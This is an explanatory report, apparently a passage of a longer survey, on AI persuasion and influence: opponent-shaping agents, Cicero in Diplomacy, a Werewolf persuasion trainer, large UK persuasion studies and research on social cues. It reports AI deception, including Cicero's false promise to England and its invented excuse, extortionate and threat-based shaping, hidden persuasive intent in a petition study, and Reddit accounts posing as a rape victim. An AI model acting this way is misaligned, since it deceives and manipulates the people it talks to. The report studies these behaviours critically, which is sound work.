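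Repetition can change this. Suppose a partner's cooperation now raises an agent's probability of cooperating next round by *r*. By cooperating, the partner gives up 1 and gains 2*r* on average, so it comes out ahead if *r* is above one half, ignoring any effects in later rounds. An ordinary learning agent treats its partner's policy as fixed, so it doesn't take into account that raising its own *r* would teach the partner to cooperate.

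Jakob Foerster and colleagues addressed this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), usually shortened to LOLA. If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two agents' policies, an ordinary learner tries to improve its expected reward V(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to improve

V(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner is about to make as it learns. This change depends on θ₁, so the agent can look for a policy that makes its partner learn something useful. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts, LOLA agents learned a form of tit-for-tat, cooperating if the other had just cooperated and defecting if it had defected. Neither agent cared about the other's reward.

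LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner that isn't trying to shape anyone, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), the agents fail because they try to "enforce compliance" by pushing ahead and assuming that the other will respond. Both papers offer corrections, but an agent's influence still depends on how well it predicts how its partner learns.

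Newer methods learn to shape by trial and error. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied one such method to two copies of Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. One copy was the shaper and the other its opponent. In each trial, they played five sets of 20 rounds. The opponent learned after every set, while the shaper learned only at the end of the trial, from its total reward, so it was also rewarded for actions that helped it only after the opponent had changed. The shaper received the latest moves and a count of how often each outcome had occurred, but had no explicit model of the opponent's beliefs or learning method.

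Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper instead steered its opponent towards outcomes it could exploit, in that game and in two others. It also steered opponents towards mutually beneficial outcomes in a coordination game and in a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma. The method is the same in all these games, and the payoffs determine whether the opponent benefits.

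Exploitation can take the form of extortion. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can guarantee itself a fixed multiple of the other's gains. With the payoffs above, an extortionate player could follow these rules:

- If both cooperated last time, cooperate with probability 0.8.
- If only the other player cooperated, cooperate with probability 0.5.
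- If only the extortionist cooperated, cooperate with probability 0.3.
- If both defected, defect.

The other player does best by always cooperating, which earns it about −1.57 per round, compared with −2 from mutual defection. The extortionist earns about −0.71, so it gets three quarters of their combined gain over mutual defection. A partner that follows only its own rewards will learn to accept this unequal split. Lu, Willi and colleagues introduced a shaping method called M-FOS in 2022 and reported that it learned this kind of extortion.

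Whether this is coercion depends on the baseline, as it did with the warehouses that share trucks. Whether the victim complies or refuses, it is better off than under mutual defection but worse off than under equal cooperation. In the usual story, though, defecting means testifying against a partner, which injures the partner by adding two years to their sentence rather than just withholding a favour. Using defection to extract an unequal share therefore looks coercive. An agent playing tit-for-tat also punishes defection, but it demands only as much cooperation as it offers.

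The game of Chicken is a clearer case. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight wins if the other swerves, but if neither swerves, they crash. Garcia Segura and colleagues found successful exploitation in Chicken, among other games. A player that teaches its opponent to swerve by being ready to crash is making a threat, even if it never sends a message.

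### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Before each turn they negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once. Players often need each other's support to succeed, but nobody has to keep a promise. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta, describes Cicero, an agent that plays the full game, including the negotiation.

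Cicero combines a language model with a separate planner. On each turn, it works roughly as follows:

1. It predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, using a model that has learned from human games.
2. The planner looks for better moves for each player, with a penalty for straying too far from what people would probably do. Cicero then chooses its own best moves against these predictions.
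3. The chosen moves become an "intent", which also includes moves that Cicero would like the other player to make. The language model writes messages to fit this intent.
4. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would give away too much.

Cicero repeats the process as replies arrive, so what others say can change its plans. The researchers trained its dialogue model on messages from human games, labelled with the moves that the players seemed to have in mind. This links an offer of support, for example, to a particular move on the board. Cicero predicts what people will do, but it doesn't separately model what they believe or use the nested beliefs described earlier in the report.

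The penalty in the second step matters because a planner that assumed perfectly rational opponents could play well against copies of itself and still misjudge people, who bear grudges and return favours. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Cicero was also very good at tactics, so these results don't establish that it won by persuading people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) examined this in two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero won most of them, but the researchers concluded that it had "not mastered the nuances of communication and persuasion". They thought people were still better at using conversation to persuade, deceive and negotiate, and at keeping what they said consistent with what they did. Cicero's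 success seems to have come mainly from strategy, but its messages may have mattered too, since a player who says nothing in Diplomacy can struggle to find allies. A direct test would compare Cicero with a version that uses the same planner but sends empty or random messages.

People also disagree about whether Cicero was honest. Its developers called it largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to, because its messages matched the moves it was planning when it sent them. The planner could later choose different moves, so Cicero could break a promise without having lied when making it.

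Park, Goldstein and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2023), argue that this is too generous. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England trusted it. A change of plan doesn't explain this well, because Cicero made the agreement with Germany before the promise to England. In another example, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and later told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

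Both messages were false in ways that could mislead people, whatever one thinks about a program's intentions. The girlfriend message probably came from imitating human chat and had no obvious strategic purpose. The promise to England is more serious because it served Cicero's plan. It also shows the limits of checking each message against the next set of moves, since a message that seems cooperative can be misleading if Cicero has made a deal with another player.

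### Training words for their effect on the next speaker

Cicero's planner chooses the moves, and its language model then writes messages to match them. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Leading the Follower*, instead trains a model to choose words for their effect on the next speaker. The title refers to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts first and a follower responds, so the leader can choose with the response in mind.

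The researchers worked mainly with games of hidden roles, such as Werewolf. In their version, two of the seven players are werewolves, and the others, the villagers, try to identify them and vote them out. A villager who suspects someone also has to convince the rest, while a werewolf has to get the villagers to suspect someone else.

The system first lists three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that it would not. A large language model drafts a statement, and a smaller model, the Refiner, produces several rewordings. A third model then estimates how likely the next player would be to give each listed reply after hearing each rewording. The reward is

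Σ ln P(desired reply) − Σ ln P(undesired reply)

A rewording that doubles the probability of one desired reply and halves the probability of one undesired reply gains 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39. Training makes the Refiner more likely to produce the rewordings that score best.

Zhang and colleagues added the trained Refiner to existing agents and ran 500 games of Werewolf with mixed groups of players. The strongest earlier agent won 38.6% of its games without the Refiner and 44.7% with it. The gains in two other hidden-role games were 3 to 4 percentage points. A simpler agent improved much more when whole teams used the Refiner. Its win rate as villagers against the unmodified version rose from 18% to 52%, although each figure comes from only 50 games.

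Nearly all the benefit came from encouraging desired replies. When the researchers rewarded the Refiner only for making undesired replies less likely, villagers still won 18% of the time, apparently because knowing which replies to avoid gives little guidance on what to say.

Sixteen volunteers also played five games each with six AI agents. The strongest earlier agent received 0.54 votes per game from human players without the Refiner and 0.39 with it, so people seem to have found the agent less suspicious with the Refiner. Its win rate rose from 41.3% to 44.1%, compared with 40% for the volunteers, but with so few games the difference could easily be due to chance.

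Training also made the statements longer, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to added rhetorical detail. Some of the improvement might therefore come from the extra length, and a fair test would compare statements of equal length. Like the reward for filling taxis, the Refiner's reward doesn't penalise falsehood, so a werewolf's lie can score as well as a villager's sound argument.

The system uses a model of the listener only during training, to score possible rewordings. This model is given the next player's hidden role, which the speaker could not know in a real game. During play, the Refiner produces a single rewording from the rules, the conversation and its own role, without the listener model. It may have learned something general about how listeners react, or just a persuasive style that works on most of them. Its success with drafts from two language models that supplied no training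 data is consistent with either explanation. A better test would give it listeners who respond to the same words in opposite ways and check whether its rewordings change.

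## How well AI systems persuade people in conversation

In most experiments on AI persuasion, a language model chats with a member of the public and tries to change their opinion on a political issue. Researchers ask for the person's opinion before and after the chat. These experiments are now large enough to show how persuasive the models are and, to some extent, why.

### From parity to large effects

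Early models persuaded people about as well as other people did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared models with human persuaders. The difference, measured as Hedges' *g* (the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers), was 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If opinions on a 100-point scale typically vary by 25 points, a *g* of 0.02 is a gap of half a point.

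The results varied widely between studies. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, and five of those messages came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Hölbling and colleagues explained about 82% of the variation between studies by combining the model, the format and the topic. But with only 12 results, this close fit could be due to chance, and none of the three factors was significant alone.

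In December 2025, *Science* published a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. It involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, and the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Kobi Hackenburg, who works at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also led two later studies described below.

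A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them by 2.9 points more. The conversation may have been more persuasive because the model adapted its arguments to each person, but nine minutes of conversation also contains much more material than a 200-word message.

The researchers then tested what makes a model more persuasive. The table shows the average gain from each change.

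| Change | Extra effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect, in open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect, in companies' finished models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
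| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The second model resembles the listener model that Zhang and colleagues used to train their Werewolf players, except that it also operated during the conversation. According to the study's preprint, choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched an older version of GPT-4o. Training the open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive.

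Using information about the person made surprisingly little difference to how persuasive the model was. The researchers told the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons they gave for it. They also used these details, along with others such as age, gender and political party, to train the persuading model and the model that chose its replies. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment, and the average gain was 0.4 points on top of an effect of 8.5 points.

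Telling models to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on open questions and sympathetic listening, depend more on the listener, and both did worse than this basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

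Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. A language model with web search rated 81% of 466,769 claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims received that rating, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of the claims in those conversations would be inaccurate.

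The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Telling one model to invent information made it no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model producing many claims may run out of reliable ones.

### AI against practised persuaders

The *Science* study had no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments designed to give people the best possible chance of out-persuading AI. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

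In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about one of 10 positions on UK policy. A website then paired them at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Each pair took turns typing, typically for about 14 minutes, and participants then answered the same questions again. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to rely on information. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. Tomaino (2026) reports in *From People to Prompts* that being told this can change how readily people accept an argument.

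The random laypeople were online workers from a sample representative of the UK. The selected laypeople were the top performers among 1,154 such workers in a four-round persuasion tournament. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for.

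| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | Tournament, 4 days' notice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

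The best random laypeople could earn a £10 bonus. The other three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation that averaged about £8 and was larger the more persuasive they were relative to AI. Lack of motivation is therefore a poor explanation for AI's lead.

No individual reliably beat AI either. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI, although the statistical method pulls unusual individual results towards the group average. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

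The format probably favoured the AI systems, though. Canvassers usually work face to face, and competitive debaters mostly speak rather than type. The website disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use text from an AI system, but this also kept human persuaders from pasting in arguments they had prepared. They couldn't type while waiting for a reply, either. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that these restrictions may have slowed the human persuaders down, and that persuaders who already know their audience might do better.

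### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The researchers next tried to close the gap, first by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point.

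After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. AI's lead within each experiment fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards. (The lead of 4.6 in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it uses AI's average over three experiments.)

Limiting the AI's speed and message length had a much larger effect. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers added a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before replying. The difference between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. The unrestricted AI beat the restricted version by 4.2 points.

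The restriction cut the average number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The slowed AI persuaded participants less, although they found it more humanlike. They rated it about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much.

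### Volume or insight

These results suggest that AI's lead came mainly from delivering more information, rather than from better insight into the listener. If AI had led by working out what each person cared about, it should have kept some of that lead when limited to short messages, since a well-chosen argument can fit into 55 words. Across 13 human and AI groups, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

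The human conversations also provide little evidence that attending to the listener makes people more persuasive. In 71% of them, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. Together with the small effect of personal information in the *Science* study, this is the best evidence so far that an agent can change people's opinions without understanding them very well.

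The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, however. The coached debaters' 54% increase was about 1.6 claims, which implies that they made between four and five per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or answered people's objections better, but nobody has tested this.

The experiment also changed the length and speed of the AI's messages together, so it can't show which mattered more. Long, fast messages may leave people less time to think of objections. Counting both words and claims helped a little, because the number of claims predicted persuasion better, but the researchers did not randomly vary the number of claims on its own.

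Hackenburg and colleagues list three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little. People might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without considering what is on it. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person.

At the station, the student hesitates because the salesman might leave. An assistant that sends 40 facts about the taxi will probably mention that the salesman has confirmed. The student will then wait, even though the assistant never worked out why the student was hesitating. Sending more facts here gets the same result as understanding the student, but only if the student keeps reading.

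Researchers could separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of tailoring them by giving everyone the same number of claims in messages of the same length. Half the participants would get claims the AI chose in response to their own replies, and half would get claims it chose for someone else. If both groups changed their minds equally, tailoring the claims would not matter much. The *Science* study's test of personal information comes close to this, but the models that weren't given that information still had access to what people wrote during the conversation.

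The results also bear on whether such persuasion respects people's judgement. The earlier example of an agent that sends 40 true statements in a minute to someone who has to decide at once is fairly realistic in the number of statements, but not in the time pressure. AI made 37 claims over about 14 minutes, participants could take up to four minutes over a reply, and nobody had to decide anything important. Even so, participants were very bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

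Stafford is more hopeful in *Language models are persuasive*, arguing that people will come to trust models less if the models spread invented facts. The low correlation counts against this happening within a single conversation, but trust could still fall over months as people check claims or hear about errors from others. That later loss of trust would do little to deter a persuader that needs to change someone's mind only once.

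### Getting people to act

People who change their answer on a survey may not act any differently. In the fourth experiment, AI therefore competed with 18 professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £824,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after the conversation.

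Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. AI persuaded more people to give (6 percentage points), but most of its advantage came from larger donations. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of a £1 bonus may reveal little about real donations. This is a fair objection to using the result to forecast fundraising, but the result is still better evidence than a survey answer because people gave up money they could have kept.

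The experiment doesn't show that the volume of information explains the difference in donations, because the researchers did not test a slowed-down AI. An earlier study gives some reason to doubt that explanation. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults talked with AI about one of several real petitions, on causes such as voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on the petition's own form.

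A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

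Information seemed to affect opinions and actions differently. In the second experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for the petition, but it raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight approaches. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6. Letting the model choose freely among all the techniques raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

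The main effects on signing are strong evidence that AI can get people to act, but the evidence that its effects on opinions and on actions are unrelated is weaker. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship hard to detect. Until larger studies show otherwise, it is safer to conclude that a model's effect on opinions is a poor guide to its effect on actions.

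A further analysis suggests why the effects on opinions and on signing might differ. Conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who did. A supporter who hasn't signed needs a reminder or an easy way to sign, not another argument. An agent might therefore do better if it could tell whether someone already supported the petition, which would require only a rough idea of their views. Letting the AI choose freely among techniques added just 2.5 points over the best single technique, so careful adaptation may not help much.

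In the petition study, the researchers told the models to hide their persuasive purpose, and some strategies encouraged people to imagine regretting not having acted or to see signing as part of who they were. Susser and colleagues would probably count much of this as manipulation because it was hidden. The study doesn't show how persuasive the models would have been if they had said at the start that they wanted a signature.

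### How long the effects last

In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policy, the researchers recontacted participants from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. 2,782 people answered the original questions again. Among the conversations the researchers could follow up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically significant.

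In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave this time.

These results help to rule out the objection that people in the original experiments were only telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear, because such politeness would be unlikely to last for 10 months. A campaign that wanted to change votes would still have to hold its conversations close to the election or repeat them. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations keep the effect going, add to it or start to annoy people.

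How quickly persuasion fades may depend on the belief. One month after the *Science* study's first experiment, participants who had talked with GPT-4o retained 36% to 42% of the original effect. Linch also cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later. The difference may arise because a conspiracy theory can rest on a few specific claims that a model can rebut once, while people keep hearing new arguments about tax or immigration.

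### Outside the laboratory

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found almost no signs that political campaigns used AI to win votes in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns should be able to use it this way if AI can beat champion debaters.

US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Some campaigns also used chatbots to text with voters. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more.

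Tadepalli's other main example is foreign propaganda. In its first report on the subject, in 2024, OpenAI described five covert influence operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many got no replies from other people, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

Tadepalli attributes the gap to the experimental conditions. Participants volunteer for a long conversation, see the messages in full and may not start with strong views, whereas a voter who gets an unexpected text can delete it.

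This is a good explanation, but the election results are weak evidence for it. An advertisement isn't a conversation, even if AI made it, and many other things can make polls wrong. Chatbots also weren't confined to the party that spent the most on AI advertisements. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who used chatbots despite disliking AI. The propaganda evidence is also weak because it comes from older models and from operations that OpenAI had caught, and a successful operation might be harder to catch.

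The low reply rate shows how a persuasive system can have almost no effect on an election. If a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% reply, it has 1,700 conversations. Even if each one moved the voter's opinion by 10 points, the average opinion among all 100,000 would move by only 0.17 points, which is too little for a poll to detect. An undetectable change is therefore consistent with both a chatbot that is as persuasive as the laboratory studies suggest and one that is much less so.

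Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. That saving would matter to a campaign, but it is modest because finding people who will listen is still expensive, even though a language model can write an argument almost for free.

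Linch puts current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. This is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because Linch also counts building relationships, attracting attention and deceiving people as persuasion. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments in contrived settings. That makes sense for estimating AI's overall influence. But weak real-world effects can reflect campaigns' lack of skill or access as well as the models' lack of ability, so they are a less reliable guide to what the models could do.

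In one field test with a contrasting result, researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. In an internal OpenAI test with similar material, hired raters had put the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. One of the Reddit accounts posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

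The Reddit test shows that AI can be very persuasive outside a paid survey when people are willing to listen. The forum's members had asked for counterarguments, so the test doesn't show that AI can persuade people who aren't interested. The test also deceived members with false identities, which probably made the AI more persuasive. If so, the result is a better measure of what an unscrupulous user could achieve than of how well AI persuades with honest argument.

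Hackenburg and colleagues agree with much of the sceptics' case. They note that people may not hold such long conversations unless they are paid, and that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. But they point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A campaign has to persuade strangers to reply, whereas a company that runs a popular assistant already has its users' attention. Evidence from unwanted campaign texts is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if such an assistant consistently favoured one side.

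A field experiment could test how well AI persuades voters in a real campaign. The campaign would randomly assign voters to get texts from AI, texts from human volunteers or no texts. Researchers would then survey all three groups, including people who never replied to the texts, since they are probably less open to persuasion than those who did.

The current gap between AI persuasion in the laboratory and in the world may not last. Linch argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) that AI's social influence is well within the human range today but could soon exceed it. Existing experiments can't settle that forecast, but they suggest that faster writing and more facts will bring limited gains in a medium where people can stop reading. A much more persuasive system might therefore need to be better at getting and keeping people's attention.

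## How social cues change what people accept from machines

A persuasive agent has to hold people's attention, and a friendly manner or an expressive face may help. These social cues can also change how people respond to the same words. Some cues give people information relevant to their decision, while others influence them despite being irrelevant to it.

### Are computers social actors?

In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University proposed that people follow the same social rules with computers as with each other, whether or not they believe that computers have feelings. Researchers call this thesis "computers are social actors". Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves argued that the response is automatic because human brains evolved when only living creatures, mostly other people, showed rich social behaviour. In their account, similar behaviour from a machine triggers the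 same reactions, even in users who know a lot about computers.

The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually review a teacher more kindly to the teacher's face than to a third party. Students took a short lesson and a test on a computer, which then displayed their score and some praise for its own teaching. They rated the computer either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, with about 10 students in each group.

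In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. A sample of that size would very probably have revealed an effect as large as the original. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers every day had rarely seen one display social behaviour.

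Another explanation Heyselaar mentions is that participants may have assumed the two machines shared data, and so were polite on both. The ratings fit this quite well, since 5.7 is close to the rating students gave in 1994 when they were being polite. But the samples were taken nearly 30 years apart in different countries, so the match could be a coincidence.

Other recent evidence is mixed. *One size fits all?* used a psychological test of consideration for others, adapted for robots, and found that people treated robots less considerately than they treat humans. But Ratan, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *CASA renovations*, found that social cues in a rental app improved people's attitudes to the e-scooters it offered. The claim that everyone automatically treats machines as people now looks too strong, but some cues still have an effect.

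In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked 12 items, including a mirror, a pistol and a quart of water, by their value for surviving in a desert. They then exchanged views with a computer whose ranking always differed from their own by the same amount. Telling some students that they and the computer formed the "blue team" had no effect. Students who were told they would receive the same evaluation as the computer moved their final rankings significantly closer to the computer's and rated its information more highly, although everyone had read the same text.

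Being evaluated together with a computer gives students a reason to cooperate with it, but no evidence that a mirror is useful in a desert. The higher ratings therefore suggest that the cue distorted the students' judgement. Students whose result depended on the computer may also have read its points more carefully and found more merit in them.

### Feedback, faces and gaze

*The Power of Negative Feedback from an Artificial Agent* (Midden and Ham, 2014) reviews four experiments in which people chose settings on a simulated washing machine, trying to get the laundry clean with as little electricity as possible. A robot called iCat, shaped like a cat's head, gave spoken feedback on their choices, such as "fantastic" or "awful", and moved its lips, eyes and eyebrows to match.

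In the first experiment, 33 people each completed 10 washes. Those who received the robot's reactions saved more energy than those who saw only an electricity meter, and disapproval changed their behaviour more than praise did. But the robot evaluated each choice, while the meter only displayed a number, so the second experiment added a screen that turned red with a buzzer or green with a pleasant ring. The screen gave about as much detail as the robot, yet the robot still had more effect. The extra savings must have come from the social form of the feedback, not from more information.

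People evidently used the robot's disapproval as information too, so it didn't work only by making them uncomfortable. In a third experiment, with 120 people, disapproval had a greater advantage over praise when consecutive washes were similar, so that people could apply what they had just learned. Praise seemed to make people in the second experiment use more electricity. Midden and Ham think that praise may suggest the energy goal has been met, which frees people to concentrate on the laundry. The savings might be smaller at home, where people have to wear the clothes they wash. But in earlier studies that Midden and Ham cite, a plain energy meter on the machine cut consumption by 18% both in the laboratory and in the field.

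Disapproval could also provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be limiting their freedom. Midden and Ham had seen reactance in earlier work with feedback that restricted users' choices. Milder cues may avoid it. *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026) tested four-legged animated characters that tried to influence people in three everyday tasks, such as disposing of rubbish. Average reactance was between 1.81 and 2.88 on a seven-point scale, and expressive behaviour provoked no more reactance than a simple bark. However, few people are likely to see an animated animal as a threat to their freedom, so a robot that tells patients to take their medicine might get a different response.

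*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) cites experiments in which gaze, gestures and facial expressions made robots more persuasive. Smiling when someone does well and frowning when they do badly also helped. But few health robots seem to use such cues. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), a review of fewer than 40 studies, found seven that mentioned gestures and five that mentioned eye contact.

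In one of those studies, a robot gestured towards a glass of water while suggesting that the person drink. The gesture gives the person useful information by directing them to the water. Steady eye contact doesn't give this kind of information and may only make the suggestion harder to refuse. An experiment could separate these two effects by having the robot look at the glass when speaking to some people and at the person's face when speaking to others.

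### Majorities and examples

In experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. Before they answered, several people secretly working for Asch all gave the same wrong answer. Many participants went along with them at least some of the time, although the right answer was easy to see.

Robots have had less consistent effects in this role. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* describes three studies. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity to robots in 2014. Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed to a group of robots, while adults tended to resist. Salomons and colleagues, using a different version of the task, found that people conformed to a group of robots.

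The children may have thought that robots were better at measuring lines, or they may have felt uncomfortable about disagreeing alone. If they trusted the robots, they were using their judgement, even if they trusted them too much, whereas pressure to agree would have bypassed that judgement. Letting children answer in private would help to separate these explanations, because discomfort about disagreeing should then matter much less. Adding machines doesn't necessarily add pressure. In a 2009 study by Fujiwara and colleagues, additional persuaders left people feeling alienated and made persuasion less successful.

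An agent can also influence people by example. For *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. A persuader agent encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second agent called Yuu joined the conversation as another target of persuasion. Yuu always began by raising doubts, then agreed with the persuader on the third of five turns in two groups and never agreed in the other. Some participants had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

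The table shows how much more people's attitudes to eating well improved, on a five-point scale, than in the group with the worst result.

| Group | Additional improvement |
|---|---|
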